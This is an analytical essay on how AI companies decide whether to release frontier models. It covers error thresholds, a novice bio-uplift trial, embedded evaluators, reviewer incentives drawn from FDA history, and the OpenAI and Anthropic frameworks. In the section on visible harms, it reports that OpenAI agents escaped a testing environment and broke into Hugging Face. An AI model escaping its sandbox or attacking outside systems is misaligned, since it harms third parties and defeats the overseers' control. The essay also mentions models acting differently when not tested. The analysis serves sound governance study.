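Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, explained in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Safeguards at Anthropic* that the company worried the model might enable a novice terrorist to make a far more destructive weapon than they otherwise could. When the company isn't sure it can rule this out, Kaplan said, "we want to bias towards caution". Anthropic could return to the weaker ASL-2 protections if further tests showed that the model didn't need stronger ones.

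OpenAI made a similar choice that summer for ChatGPT agent, which can operate a computer for a user, and then for the reasoning version of GPT-5. It treated both as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry, which requires extra safeguards, though it acknowledged having no definitive evidence that either could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

A "cannot rule out" rule reverses the burden of proof. Suppose a developer sets a limit on how much a model may help an attacker, and its tests give a range of plausible values for that help. A rule that requires proof of danger applies stricter safeguards only if the whole range is above the limit. A "cannot rule out" rule applies them if any part of the range is above it, so it misses fewer dangerous models but flags more safe ones. Less precise tests widen the range, which makes the rule flag even more safe models.

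The rule did not flag every model Anthropic released that day. The smaller Claude Sonnet 4 came out under ASL-2, according to Anthropic's system card for the two models. A false alarm about Opus 4 would have led to some over-blocking and unnecessary spending on security, but not to a false refusal, because Anthropic released the model anyway. A fairly small probability of danger is enough to justify an alarm that leads to extra safeguards instead of a refusal.

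### A trial with 153 novices

Hong and colleagues ran the largest public trial of whether AI helps beginners with laboratory work of this kind. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. From June to August 2025, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory, where they worked alone on five tasks that together model the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. They had safety training but no technical guidance, and had to find out for themselves which materials to use.

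Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also got further through most of the procedures. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in an analysis not planned in advance, they estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

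The trial is unusually relevant to Anthropic's decision about Opus 4 because participants could use Opus 4 series models with the safety classifiers off. It therefore came close to testing what a novice could do with the model without the classifiers. The results also suggest that experts were too worried. Before the trial, subject-matter experts and skilled forecasters had predicted that 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet group would complete the core tasks. Developers depend on such judgements when they can't wait for a trial.

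So few people completed the core tasks that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If AI doubled the odds of completion, raising the completion rate from 6.6% to about 12%, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect (its statistical power). If AI tripled the odds, the chance was 73%.

Suppose someone thought before the trial that AI was equally likely to double the odds or to have no effect. A non-significant result had a 64% chance of occurring if AI doubled the odds and at least a 95% chance if it had no effect. By Bayes' rule, learning only that the result was not significant should lower the probability of a doubling from 50% to about 40%. If the person had considered a tripling instead of a doubling, its probability should fall from 50% to about 22%. The result is evidence that the precautions were unnecessary, but it isn't strong evidence unless the feared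 effect was large.

Whether the pooled estimate would lead to stricter safeguards depends on the developer's rule. If the limit were a doubling of success on a typical task, a rule that required proof of danger would not apply them, because most of the range from 0.74 to 2.62 is below two, but a "cannot rule out" rule would, because some of the range is above two. An eight-week trial would still have left it unclear whether the limit had been exceeded.

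The trial also measured something narrower than the danger Anthropic had in mind. Participants didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the tasks into one project, so the trial didn't test whether AI would help with those steps. They had four hours of training in using the models and were not allowed to study outside the sessions. A determined attacker might get more help from the same model. Hong and colleagues warn against using the results as an estimate of the worst case.

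They also warn that models and users' skills are changing quickly. The trial can't show whether the biology filters on Fable 5, released a year later, were a false alarm. It suggests that the average novice would have gained little from an unprotected Opus 4, which makes a false alarm in that case more likely but doesn't prove it. Anthropic had none of this evidence when it decided, nine months before the results came out, so taking the precautions may have been the right decision even if they prove unnecessary.

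### Evaluators inside the company

In autumn 2026, Anthropic began giving outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had started work on these terms, and that the company was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. The METR team's six members have company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

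Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes how embedded evaluators can watch a model develop during training, follow the decisions about its release and talk to the staff involved. They have more time than a pre-launch test window allows. They can also compare the model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in everyday internal use, where there are fewer cues that it is being tested. They can read the private version of a risk report and ask what is missing from the public one.

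*Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic has given up its veto over METR's findings but can still require redactions. In the first large assessment on these terms, METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data, according to Bot Mutiny. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, though they would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

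METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers. METR had the right to reveal that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them, so readers at least know what kind of evidence is missing. But they have to trust METR's judgement on the central question. Such redactions are less of a problem for Anthropic's own decision-makers, who can see the original evidence.

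Evaluators inside a company also depend on its goodwill. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety before METR had reached a conclusion. METR took no payment, but it acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. One member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. SecureBio has a different problem, since it helped write some of the tests whose results it may now have to judge.

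Anthropic acknowledges that there are no agreed standards yet for what embedded evaluators may see, how they should report or who should pay them. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes making them part of AI legislation. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI platform Hugging Face, stresses that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. If only a few people with inside access can run a test, nobody else can check whether they did it properly.

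A board needs to know the sensitivity and false alarm rate of its whole release review. Even with better access, calculating them requires knowing which of the reviewed models were really harmful. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that there are no settled methods even for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. A company could start by secretly putting test models through its own review, some with known faults and some known to be harmless, and counting the reviewers' mistakes. The results would apply only to faults that someone had thought to plant.

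## What reviewers are rewarded and blamed for

A board that knew exactly how often its tests were wrong might still have reasons to ignore them. The formula for the approval threshold, B / (B + H), uses society's losses from the two errors, but reviewers also care about how each error would affect them personally. A reviewer's private threshold uses the same formula, but B is the part of the lost benefit that the reviewer feels, and H is the part of the harm that the reviewer feels.

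In the earlier example, a false approval is 50 times as bad as a false refusal (B = 1 and H = 50), and 20 of the 1,000 systems are harmful. A system that passes the test has a 0.45% chance of being harmful, and a flagged one has a 14% chance. A government official who takes the full blame for any harm but feels only a tenth of the benefits lost through a false refusal has a threshold of 0.1 / (0.1 + 50), or 0.2%, and so refuses even the systems that pass. An executive who feels all of the lost revenue but only a tenth of the harm has a threshold of 1 / (1 + 5), or 16.7%, and so approves even the flagged ones.

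| Reviewer | Private threshold | Decision | Society's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feels both losses in full | 1.96% | Release what passes the test | 298 |
| Official | 0.2% | Refuse everything | 980 |
| Executive | 16.7% | Approve everything | 1,000 |

The test result doesn't change what the official or the executive does, and society loses more than three times as much as it would if they followed it.

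A better test could change the official's decisions or the executive's, depending on what improved. If the test caught 95% of harmful systems instead of 80%, a system that passed would have a 0.11% chance of causing harm, and the official would start releasing systems that pass. The executive would still release flagged systems. If instead the test still caught 80% but its false alarm rate fell from 10% to 5%, a flagged system would have a 25% chance of causing harm, and the executive would withhold it.

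The incentives don't have to be perfect either. An official who felt more than about 23% of the lost benefits would follow the original test, and so would an executive who felt more than about 12% of the harm.

### Why officials may prefer to refuse

In the 1980 book *Free to Choose*, excerpted in American Experiment's *Milton Friedman on the FDA*, the economist Milton Friedman gave a well-known version of the argument that regulators are too cautious. He argued that an FDA official who approves a drug that kills people will be on the front page of every newspaper. If the official refuses a drug that would have saved lives, the patients die and their families never know it could have helped. The manufacturer complains, but the public dismisses it as greedy.

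Friedman's example is thalidomide, a drug that caused severe birth defects in Europe. The companies that sold it were disgraced, while President Kennedy gave a medal to Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer who had held up its approval in the United States. Friedman compared asking for an FDA without the bias to asking for a cat that barks. He didn't blame the agency's staff, because anyone in their position would face the same pressures.

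Williams (2018) reports that Alexander Schmidt, then the FDA's commissioner, said in 1974 that he couldn't find any case of a congressional committee investigating the agency's failure to approve a drug. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay* quotes Miller, a former FDA official, who wrote that one mistaken approval made in good faith can ruin a career, so officials often decide defensively. *Deadly Overcaution*, from the free-market think tank CEI, asks how many people died waiting for each newly approved life-saving drug.

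These arguments explain the direction of the pressure on reviewers but not its strength. The thalidomide case is also less typical than it looks. Most correct refusals go unrewarded because nobody finds out that they were correct. Kelsey's won praise because other countries had approved the drug and everyone could see the results. Politics also played a part, since a Senate subcommittee leaked the story to *The Washington Post* to help pass a drug law, according to a former FDA official's essay in the magazine Asterisk.

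### When the people who are waiting can complain

*Reputation and Power* (Carpenter, 2007), a political scientist's history of the FDA, argues that the agency's power depends on a reputation that inspires "praise and fear". The agency has to protect that reputation with several audiences, including Congress, scientists, drug companies and patients. Approving a dangerous drug therefore harms the agency, as Friedman said, but refusing or delaying a drug also harms it when the people who want the drug are organised.

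AIDS and cancer patients showed this in the 1980s when they attacked the FDA as immoral for keeping drugs from dying people. Carpenter thinks these attacks changed the agency's behaviour far more than economists' complaints about slow approvals had. The FDA let patients with no alternatives use experimental drugs and began accepting evidence that companies could collect faster. The activists made officials feel more of B in the formula.

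In *Why Do Bigger Firms Receive Faster Drug Approvals?*, Carpenter, Feinstein and colleagues (2004) looked for these pressures in the review times of 766 new drugs submitted from 1979 to 2000. They call approval "reputationally irreversible", because quickly recalling a dangerous drug doesn't repair the damage to an agency's reputation and may add to it by admitting the mistake. The agency therefore gains from waiting for more information, especially at the start of a review.

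The researchers concluded that patient pressure speeds up approval of the first drugs for a disease and then weakens, because patients who have a treatment have less reason to campaign for another. Companies that had submitted more drugs also got faster decisions. Together, these two effects explained up to 70% of large companies' advantage in approval times. They also collected data on lobbying budgets, but found no consistent evidence that political influence explained the advantage.

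The study's statistical method assumes that drugs without approval don't differ in important ways from approved drugs, which Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge is false. Experienced companies may also write better applications, which would look the same in the data as officials trusting a familiar name. A separate study of 884 applications, quoted in Overcoming Bias' *FDA Serves Status*, found that drugs from companies with the highest scientific standing spent about 200 fewer days in review.

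Carpenter's theory is also harder to test than Friedman's. *Drug Kingpin*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology, praises Carpenter's book as history but finds it less useful for understanding what motivates regulators. The theory can explain a slow FDA as protecting its reputation for safety and a fast one as protecting its reputation with patients. It makes a prediction only when it is clear in advance which audience will put more pressure on the agency, as with the first drug for a well-organised group of patients.

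### Whose complaints an AI reviewer hears

Friedman's argument holds only if the victims of a refusal are unknown and the only people who speak for them are easy to ignore. But a developer refused permission to release a frontier model is rich, well organised and able to reach millions of users directly. OpenAI, for example, objected publicly to the limits on GPT-5.6.

Politicians criticise caution about AI as well as recklessness. Stan's *‘Panic-inducing’* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Senator Bernie Moreno accused Anthropic's Dario Amodei of an "alarmist approach" and called his comments "panic-inducing". BNN Bloomberg's *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026) reports that other lawmakers had called for new rules a month earlier, after an Anthropic researcher warned that AI could escape human control. An official who refused to approve a popular model could well face the kind of congressional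 investigation that Schmidt had never seen.

However, a developer will push hardest for its profitable models, and its revenue reflects only part of what users lose when a model is held back. A model that would help a few thousand people with a rare disease might bring in little money, and those people may go as unnoticed as Friedman's patients.

Large developers sometimes ask for stricter rules. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it was pushing for mandatory national safety requirements, according to Business Standard's *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* (2026). OpenAI may sincerely want them, but strict rules can also protect established companies from new competitors, as Friedman argued about drugs. If AI officials come to trust the developers they know best, as Carpenter and colleagues think FDA officials do, newcomers could be at a disadvantage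 even without lobbying.

The harms of AI also differ from those of thalidomide because only some are as visible. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a testing environment and broke into Hugging Face. Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) published a letter questioning OpenAI about the incident and about reports that it had limited an independent audit. But if a chatbot slowly makes its users more isolated or easier to manipulate, there may be no single event to investigate.

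Suppose the official with a threshold of 0.2% reviews a system whose harms are hard to trace, and expects to be blamed for only one in a hundred of them. The harm now counts for 0.5 in the official's decision instead of 50, and the threshold becomes 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.5), or 16.7%, the same as the executive's. The same person could therefore be far too strict about cyberattacks and far too lax about manipulation.

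### What people inside a company stand to lose

An announced launch date puts pressure on a company's reviewers, because customers and investors notice if the company misses it. Government reviewers face similar pressure. In Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008), Carpenter explains that investors, financial analysts and patient groups start to weigh in when the FDA nears a review deadline.

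Many employees also own shares in the company, so a delay that lowers its value costs them money. In 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". The letter said AI companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight", according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024).

Competition can push a company towards release even if the company bears the full harm. Suppose that a rival's safe model gives users 80% of the benefit that the company's model would. Society then loses only 0.2 instead of 1 from a false refusal, which lowers its threshold to 0.4%. But the company still loses all its revenue to the rival, so the company's threshold stays at 1.96%. It will release a system that has passed the test and has a 0.45% chance of causing harm, although society would be slightly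 better off if it didn't.

Safety staff may also fear for their jobs. OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety team in autumn 2026 (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). Two had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and one of them, Tomek Korbak, was the technical contact for METR, which was auditing it. Korbak says OpenAI told him he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR.

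OpenAI says the three researchers broke its rules on sensitive information and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company has not given details, so outsiders can't tell who is right. Whatever the reason, the dismissals could discourage colleagues who believe Korbak's account from talking openly to evaluators. The three researchers say current employees are afraid to speak up, though the researchers have an interest in saying so. Neither side says the dispute was about whether to release a model.

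Staff who think a company is reckless can damage it by leaving. When researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, the letter he posted got more than 100 million views within days. It also united three senators with very different views on AI behind one bill, according to The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026). The speaker of New York's city council then asked Coxon to testify as the council considered AI safeguards, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026).

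An executive who expects a letter like Coxon's will feel more of the harm from a bad release. But Coxon's warning was about the race to build powerful AI in general, so it is little evidence of whether the threat of a resignation could stop a particular launch.

Employees who speak out may not be able to say much. Signers of the 2024 letter said that confidentiality agreements prevented them from voicing their concerns, and Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* pointed out how few details they gave. That year OpenAI said it would not take equity away from departing staff who refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement.

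California's SB 53 now protects some of these employees. A frontier developer may not punish staff responsible for managing critical safety risks if they report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The protection covers reports to the state's attorney general, federal authorities, or colleagues with the power to act, but not to newspapers or outside evaluators such as METR. The law makes it safer to report a possible false approval but does not protect someone who objects that the company is wrongly holding a model back.

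### How the approval rule shapes the evidence

A developer that wants approval usually pays for the tests and decides when to stop testing and whether to apply. Henry and Ottaviani (2019), in *Research and the Approval Process*, model this as a game between an applicant and an evaluator. The applicant pays for research and gains the same amount from approval whether the product is good or bad. The evaluator gains if an approved product is good and loses if it is bad. Both see the results as they come in and update the probability that the product is good.

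The applicant keeps testing until q reaches one of two limits. At the upper limit, S, the evaluator approves the product. At the lower limit, s, the applicant gives up because further testing isn't worth the cost. An evaluator who had to decide immediately would approve once q reached H / (B + H), which is 98.04% in the board's example. (This is the approval threshold of 1.96% expressed as a chance of being safe.)

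A stricter evaluator raises the approval standard, S. The applicant then expects to pay for more tests with less chance of success, so it gives up on doubtful products sooner. It collects more evidence on products that look good and less on those that look bad, even though some that look bad are good. An evaluator who sees only the finished applications won't notice the good products that were abandoned.

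The results also depend on who can stop the testing. If the applicant can ask for approval only once, and the evaluator must answer yes or no, the applicant will ask as soon as q reaches 98.04%, because further testing could only lower its chances. In the extreme case where research is free and nobody minds waiting, all 980 safe systems get approved, but so do 19.6 of the 20 harmful ones on average. Those cause 980 in harm, which is what the board would lose by refusing everything, so the board gains nothing from the testing.

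Suppose the evaluator can send the applicant back for more tests. Since the applicant pays for them, the evaluator keeps asking until the harm from delay outweighs the value of more information. Applicants expect this, so they give up on doubtful products earlier.

Henry and Ottaviani find that the evaluator can do better by committing in advance to a more lenient standard than it would insist on case by case. Lowering the standard slightly does the evaluator little harm, because it was already close to indifferent about the last bit of evidence. The lower standard also keeps applicants testing products that they would otherwise have abandoned. Applicants benefit too, so both sides prefer the commitment.

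The FDA has become more predictable about what evidence it will accept. In 1982, the biotech company Genentech didn't ask the FDA whether it would accept the outcomes measured in a trial, and was surprised when the agency rejected the product. The agency now meets companies beforehand and publishes detailed descriptions of the evidence it expects, according to Asterisk.

But commitment isn't always best for society. If research is free and instant, it eliminates both kinds of error. If research is expensive or delay is harmful, applicants give up too early under any rule, and the evaluator may also set the bar too high because it ignores the applicant's profits. Henry and Ottaviani find that it can then be better for society to let the applicant decide when to stop and ask for a yes-or-no answer. This result counts the applicant's profits as part of social welfare, which some would dispute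 for an AI company.

The model suggests that an AI developer will test a doubtful system more thoroughly if it knows which results will be enough for approval. The same applies to a product team that needs approval from its company's headquarters. But a standard set in advance can quickly become outdated, as happened when Anthropic's models got nearly everything right on the company's tests of automated AI research.

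The model also assumes that the evaluator sees every result, or at least knows how long the research lasted and can verify what the applicant discloses. A release board that receives only favourable test results can't tell how many other tests the developer ran.

### Changing the incentives

A company can have its reviewers report to its directors instead of the head of product, and stop tying their pay to launches or the share price. This would remove much of the executive's reason to approve flagged systems. But reviewers who gain nothing from a good release and still get blamed for a bad one are in the same position as Friedman's official. Job security may not solve this. Miller complained that lifetime tenure was supposed to free civil servants to consider only the public interest, but hadn't. The company could also judge reviewers on the benefits lost through their delays and refusals,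 but it would have to estimate those benefits because nobody observed them.

Liability makes the company pay for more of the harm. In 1937, a medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide killed 107 patients, and in Friedman's account other manufacturers saw how much such a disaster could cost them and began testing drugs before selling them. In the example, liability wouldn't have to cover all of the harm, because the executive would withhold flagged systems if the share she bore rose from 10% to slightly more than 12%.

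But a company can't pay more than it has. In the earlier case where one of the 20 harmful systems would do 10,000 units of harm and the rest 50 each, the board should release nothing. Suppose the company would go bankrupt after paying 500. It expects to pay an average of 72.5 per harmful system, which gives it a threshold of 1.36%, so it releases everything that passes the test.

Full liability can also make a company too cautious, because users often get more from a product than they pay for it. If revenue is only a fifth of the total benefit, a company that pays for all the harm has a threshold of 0.4% and refuses even systems that pass. Liability does little about diffuse harms, since a court has to connect the damage to the model.

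Publishing the reasons for refusals would let researchers and would-be users challenge them, so reviewers would face more of the consequences of a mistaken refusal. The law prevented the FDA from doing this for drugs. Carpenter and colleagues explain that the agency could not even acknowledge an application before approval, because the information belonged to the company. AI developers would also object that publication would expose their trade secrets. A detailed explanation of why a model is dangerous could also help someone build or misuse a similar one.

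Publicity also gives the most influence to whoever is best organised. In 2016, the head of the FDA's drug centre overruled her staff and approved Exondys, a treatment for a fatal muscle disease, despite limited evidence that it worked. Asterisk cites the decision as one reason critics think the agency is too close to patient advocates. An AI developer with millions of users could organise a much larger campaign against a published refusal, even a correct one.

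## How AI companies' release reviews work

How these pressures affect a release depends on who makes the final decision. At OpenAI, the chief executive decides and can reject the advice of an internal safety group. At Anthropic, the chief executive decides together with the staff member responsible for the company's safety policy.

Anthropic and OpenAI describe their review procedures in published frameworks. Anthropic published the first in 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI. The frameworks deal with the worst harms. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers "severe harm", which means killing or gravely injuring thousands of people or causing hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. OpenAI handles smaller harms separately.

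### OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group

OpenAI's framework tracks three kinds of capability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two danger levels, "High" and "Critical". In biology, a model reaches High if it gives a novice meaningfully more help in making a known threat than the tools available in 2021. It reaches Critical if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can make one without human help once connected to the right equipment. A model at High needs adequate safeguards before release, and a model at Critical needs them during development.

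A new or updated deployment needs a review if it could plausibly reach one of these levels and an earlier review hasn't already dealt with the risk. This includes every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release, and agents that are much more capable than earlier ones, even if only staff will use them. Changes to an existing model can also require a review, such as publishing its weights or letting customers fine-tune it.

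OpenAI's review starts with automated tests. The company decides in advance what score on each test would suggest that a model has reached a danger level. To approximate what a determined attacker could achieve, staff test a version of the model that has the best available tools and almost never refuses dangerous requests. The results go into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of leaders from different parts of the company.

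The group can conclude that the model has or hasn't reached a danger level, or it can ask for a "deep dive", which may involve expert testers, outside evaluators or laboratory studies. It considers both the test scores and how reliable the tests are.

If the model has reached High, OpenAI's staff write a Safeguards Report listing the ways the harm could happen, the safeguards against each, how well they work and how much risk remains. The group can then recommend release, ask for more evidence about the safeguards, or propose stronger safeguards or a more limited release. OpenAI wants these recommendations to be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible", so it does recognise that caution has drawbacks.

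The chief executive, or a delegate, makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk. That person can reject the group's recommendation or decide without waiting for one. OpenAI states that the group cannot "filibuster". The chief executive or the same delegate also appoints the group's members for one-year terms and chooses its chair, who makes the final decision within the group.

OpenAI's board of directors can reverse the decision. In an update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) wrote that the board's Safety and Security Committee can delay a major release until safety concerns are resolved. When California and Delaware allowed OpenAI to restructure as a public benefit corporation, they required its directors to consider only the company's mission in safety and security decisions. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) considers this the most important of 20 concessions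 that the two states obtained. The mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. Directors who take that seriously would have to consider what people lose when a release is refused as well as the harm a release could cause, but they could ignore the share price.

For major releases, OpenAI publishes what it tested, the results and its reasons for going ahead. It adds information about safeguards if the model is above the High threshold, and it can redact details to protect trade secrets or safety. Employees can ask for a summary of the group's recommendation, but OpenAI doesn't promise to publish the recommendation, so outsiders might never learn if the chief executive overruled the group.

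The framework requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but OpenAI gives no maximum probability for that harm. The critical commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that it is very unclear what level of assurance would be enough for the safeguards against misuse. The group can therefore apply a different approval threshold to each model without breaking any rule.

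OpenAI's second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, covers its legal obligations in California and the European Union. It applies to much smaller disasters, with a threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. It also covers harmful manipulation, such as influence operations, which the Preparedness Framework leaves out. But OpenAI's methods for assessing manipulation are at an early stage, and the company thinks monitoring after release is often a better response than testing beforehand. This makes sense for harms that appear only with wide use, but the release gate then does little to prevent them.

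### Anthropic's Risk Reports

Anthropic bases its procedure on a regular report covering multiple models instead of a separate report for each release. Under version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. The report covers every publicly available model, as well as models in internal use if they pose significantly greater risks than those in earlier reports, either from dangerous behaviour by the model itself or from automated research.

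If Anthropic releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed in public, it must publish a risk analysis with the release rather than wait for its next report. For a model in internal use, it must publish the analysis within 30 days of determining that the model poses significantly greater risks. Staff may therefore have been using the model for weeks before anyone outside the company can read about those risks.

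Anthropic's experts draft each Risk Report. They describe how a catastrophe could happen, what the models can do, how they behave, which protections are in place and how much risk remains. They must also explain whether the benefits justify that risk, and if so why. Anthropic's procedure is closer than OpenAI's to the approval rule described earlier, because whoever decides sees both the benefits and the harms. However, the policy doesn't require numerical estimates of either.

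Colleagues look for weaknesses in the draft report, and Anthropic usually also asks trusted outsiders for comments. The report then goes to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy. They decide whether the assessment is good enough and what it means for developing or releasing models. If both have to agree, the officer has a veto that OpenAI's advisory group lacks. But the policy doesn't specify what happens if they disagree or who can remove the officer.

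The chief executive and the officer share the approved report and their decisions with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects most of Anthropic's directors. The people who can overrule the chief executive therefore usually hear about a decision after it has been made. They have to approve the report only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other developers already impose.

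Outside reviewers also get involved late. Anthropic must commission a full external review only if a model has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and the redactions would prevent an outside researcher from judging the company's conclusions. The trust can also ask for a review. Anthropic gives the reviewers the report within a week of sending it to the board and the trust, and asks them to comment within 30 days. It hopes eventually to have reviews finished before the board and the trust consider the report. For now, a critical review could damage Anthropic's reputation or persuade the board to intervene, but it couldn't delay a release by itself.

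Anthropic publishes a version of the report that shows where it has removed material, and at least 200 employees can read the full text. About once a year, an outside firm checks whether the company followed its main procedures, but not whether its decisions were right.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | A deployment that could plausibly reach a new danger level | The calendar, or a significantly more capable or riskier model |
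| **Evidence** | Capabilities Report, then Safeguards Report if needed | Risk Report, or a separate analysis of one model |
| **Who advises** | Safety Advisory Group | Internal experts, and usually outsiders |
| **Who decides** | Chief executive or a delegate | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| **Who can overrule** | Board of directors | Board of directors, which normally learns of the decision afterwards |
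| **What the public sees** | Test results and reasons for major releases | Redacted Risk Reports and analyses of some new models |

Neither framework requires the company to publish how many systems it has reviewed, how many it refused or how long the reviews took. Those numbers would show whether the reviewers ever refuse anything and how much delay they cause, though not which refusals were mistakes.

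Anthropic's early experience suggests that the timetable can affect a review's quality. Its first policy required tests every three months. In an account of its first year under that policy, Anthropic (2026) admitted that it had finished one round three days late and that some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It then changed the interval to six months because the shorter one had led teams to test often instead of improving their methods. Six months is a long time between thorough tests, though, for a model that changes quickly.

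### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

The first version of Anthropic's policy had a much stricter rule. It defined levels of capability and the protections each required. According to GovAI, the company would pause development and deployment if it couldn't put those protections in place before its models reached the next level.

Anthropic removed that promise on 24 February 2026, when it completely rewrote the policy. It described the rewrite as a response to more than two years of experience with the policy (Anthropic, 2026). The new version separates what the company expects to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The industry-wide measures are more demanding, and Anthropic no longer commits to following them on its own.

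The main reason is that the danger to society depends on what every developer does. Anthropic argued that if one company stopped to build better protections while the others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The company that stopped would also lose the ability to do safety research on the most capable models. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not happened yet but considered it likely enough to prepare for.

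The argument raises the approval threshold. Suppose a harmful model would cause a loss of 50, but rivals' models would cause 45 of that even if Anthropic withheld its own. The release adds only 5, so the threshold rises from 1.96% to 16.7% if the benefit stays at 1. This is the right calculation for a company that can't influence its rivals. But if ten companies each add 5 and each reasons this way, all of them may release models they would jointly have been better off withholding. The calculation also leaves out the possibility that a promise to pause would have persuaded some rivals to make the same promise.

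Anthropic's second reason was that it had found a fixed list of protections for future models too rigid, because nobody knew in advance which ones would be needed. The policy now calls for a strong argument that a model is safe enough. This lets Anthropic use better methods as they appear, but it also makes it harder for anyone else to show that the company has broken its own rules.

Critics objected that people had relied on the original promise. In an online discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter recalled that Anthropic employees had "explicitly" called the policy a commitment and told the commenter to hold the company to it. The commenter made an exception for Anthropic's Holden Karnofsky, whose statements had seemed consistent. Another participant disagreed, noting that Karnofsky had written the report *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*.

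The critics have a good reason to give less weight to the next promise, because customers, employees and legislators can't plan around a commitment that a company may withdraw when it expects the commitment to become a burden. But their objection doesn't show that the new policy is more dangerous. If pausing alone would make the world less safe, keeping the promise would have been a mistake.

Anthropic kept some narrower commitments. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model, it will delay its own until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained or until it no longer has a significant lead. In April 2026 it clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate. Any company has that freedom, and the old policy was unusual because Anthropic had given up some of its own.

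Anthropic's board approves changes to the company's policy after consulting the trust. It has approved four further versions since February, some of which strengthened outside review. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation on each change to the framework and the chief executive decides, as with releases. The chief executive can therefore rewrite the rules they have to follow, subject to the board.

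### The White House Accord

The US government has tried to make company reviews more alike without taking over the decisions. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). At the launch, the vice president praised the administration for preferring to work with AI companies rather than regulate them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

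The Accord calls for four layers at each company: internal controls, an internal team responsible for safety, an outside auditor and a board committee that oversees the rest. Large companies already check their financial accounts in a similar way, with auditors who report to the board so that directors don't have to rely entirely on what executives tell them.

According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the administration's AI task force met the six companies on 3 December to agree on dates. The companies have until 31 December 2026 to set up their internal teams and hire auditors. Minimum standards for the internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that the board reviews also have a January date.

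Under this timetable, companies will hire their auditors up to a month before they settle the minimum standards. The auditors could use that time to learn how each company works, but they could also end up helping to write the standards they will later apply, which is the same problem SecureBio has with its tests.

The Accord doesn't give any of the four layers legal power to stop a release. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a description of the Accord as "nonbinding". A company could let its safety team or its internal controls block a launch, but its executives could usually change that rule. The company can also release a model after an auditor reports a problem. Only the board has authority over the chief executive, and it had that authority before the Accord.

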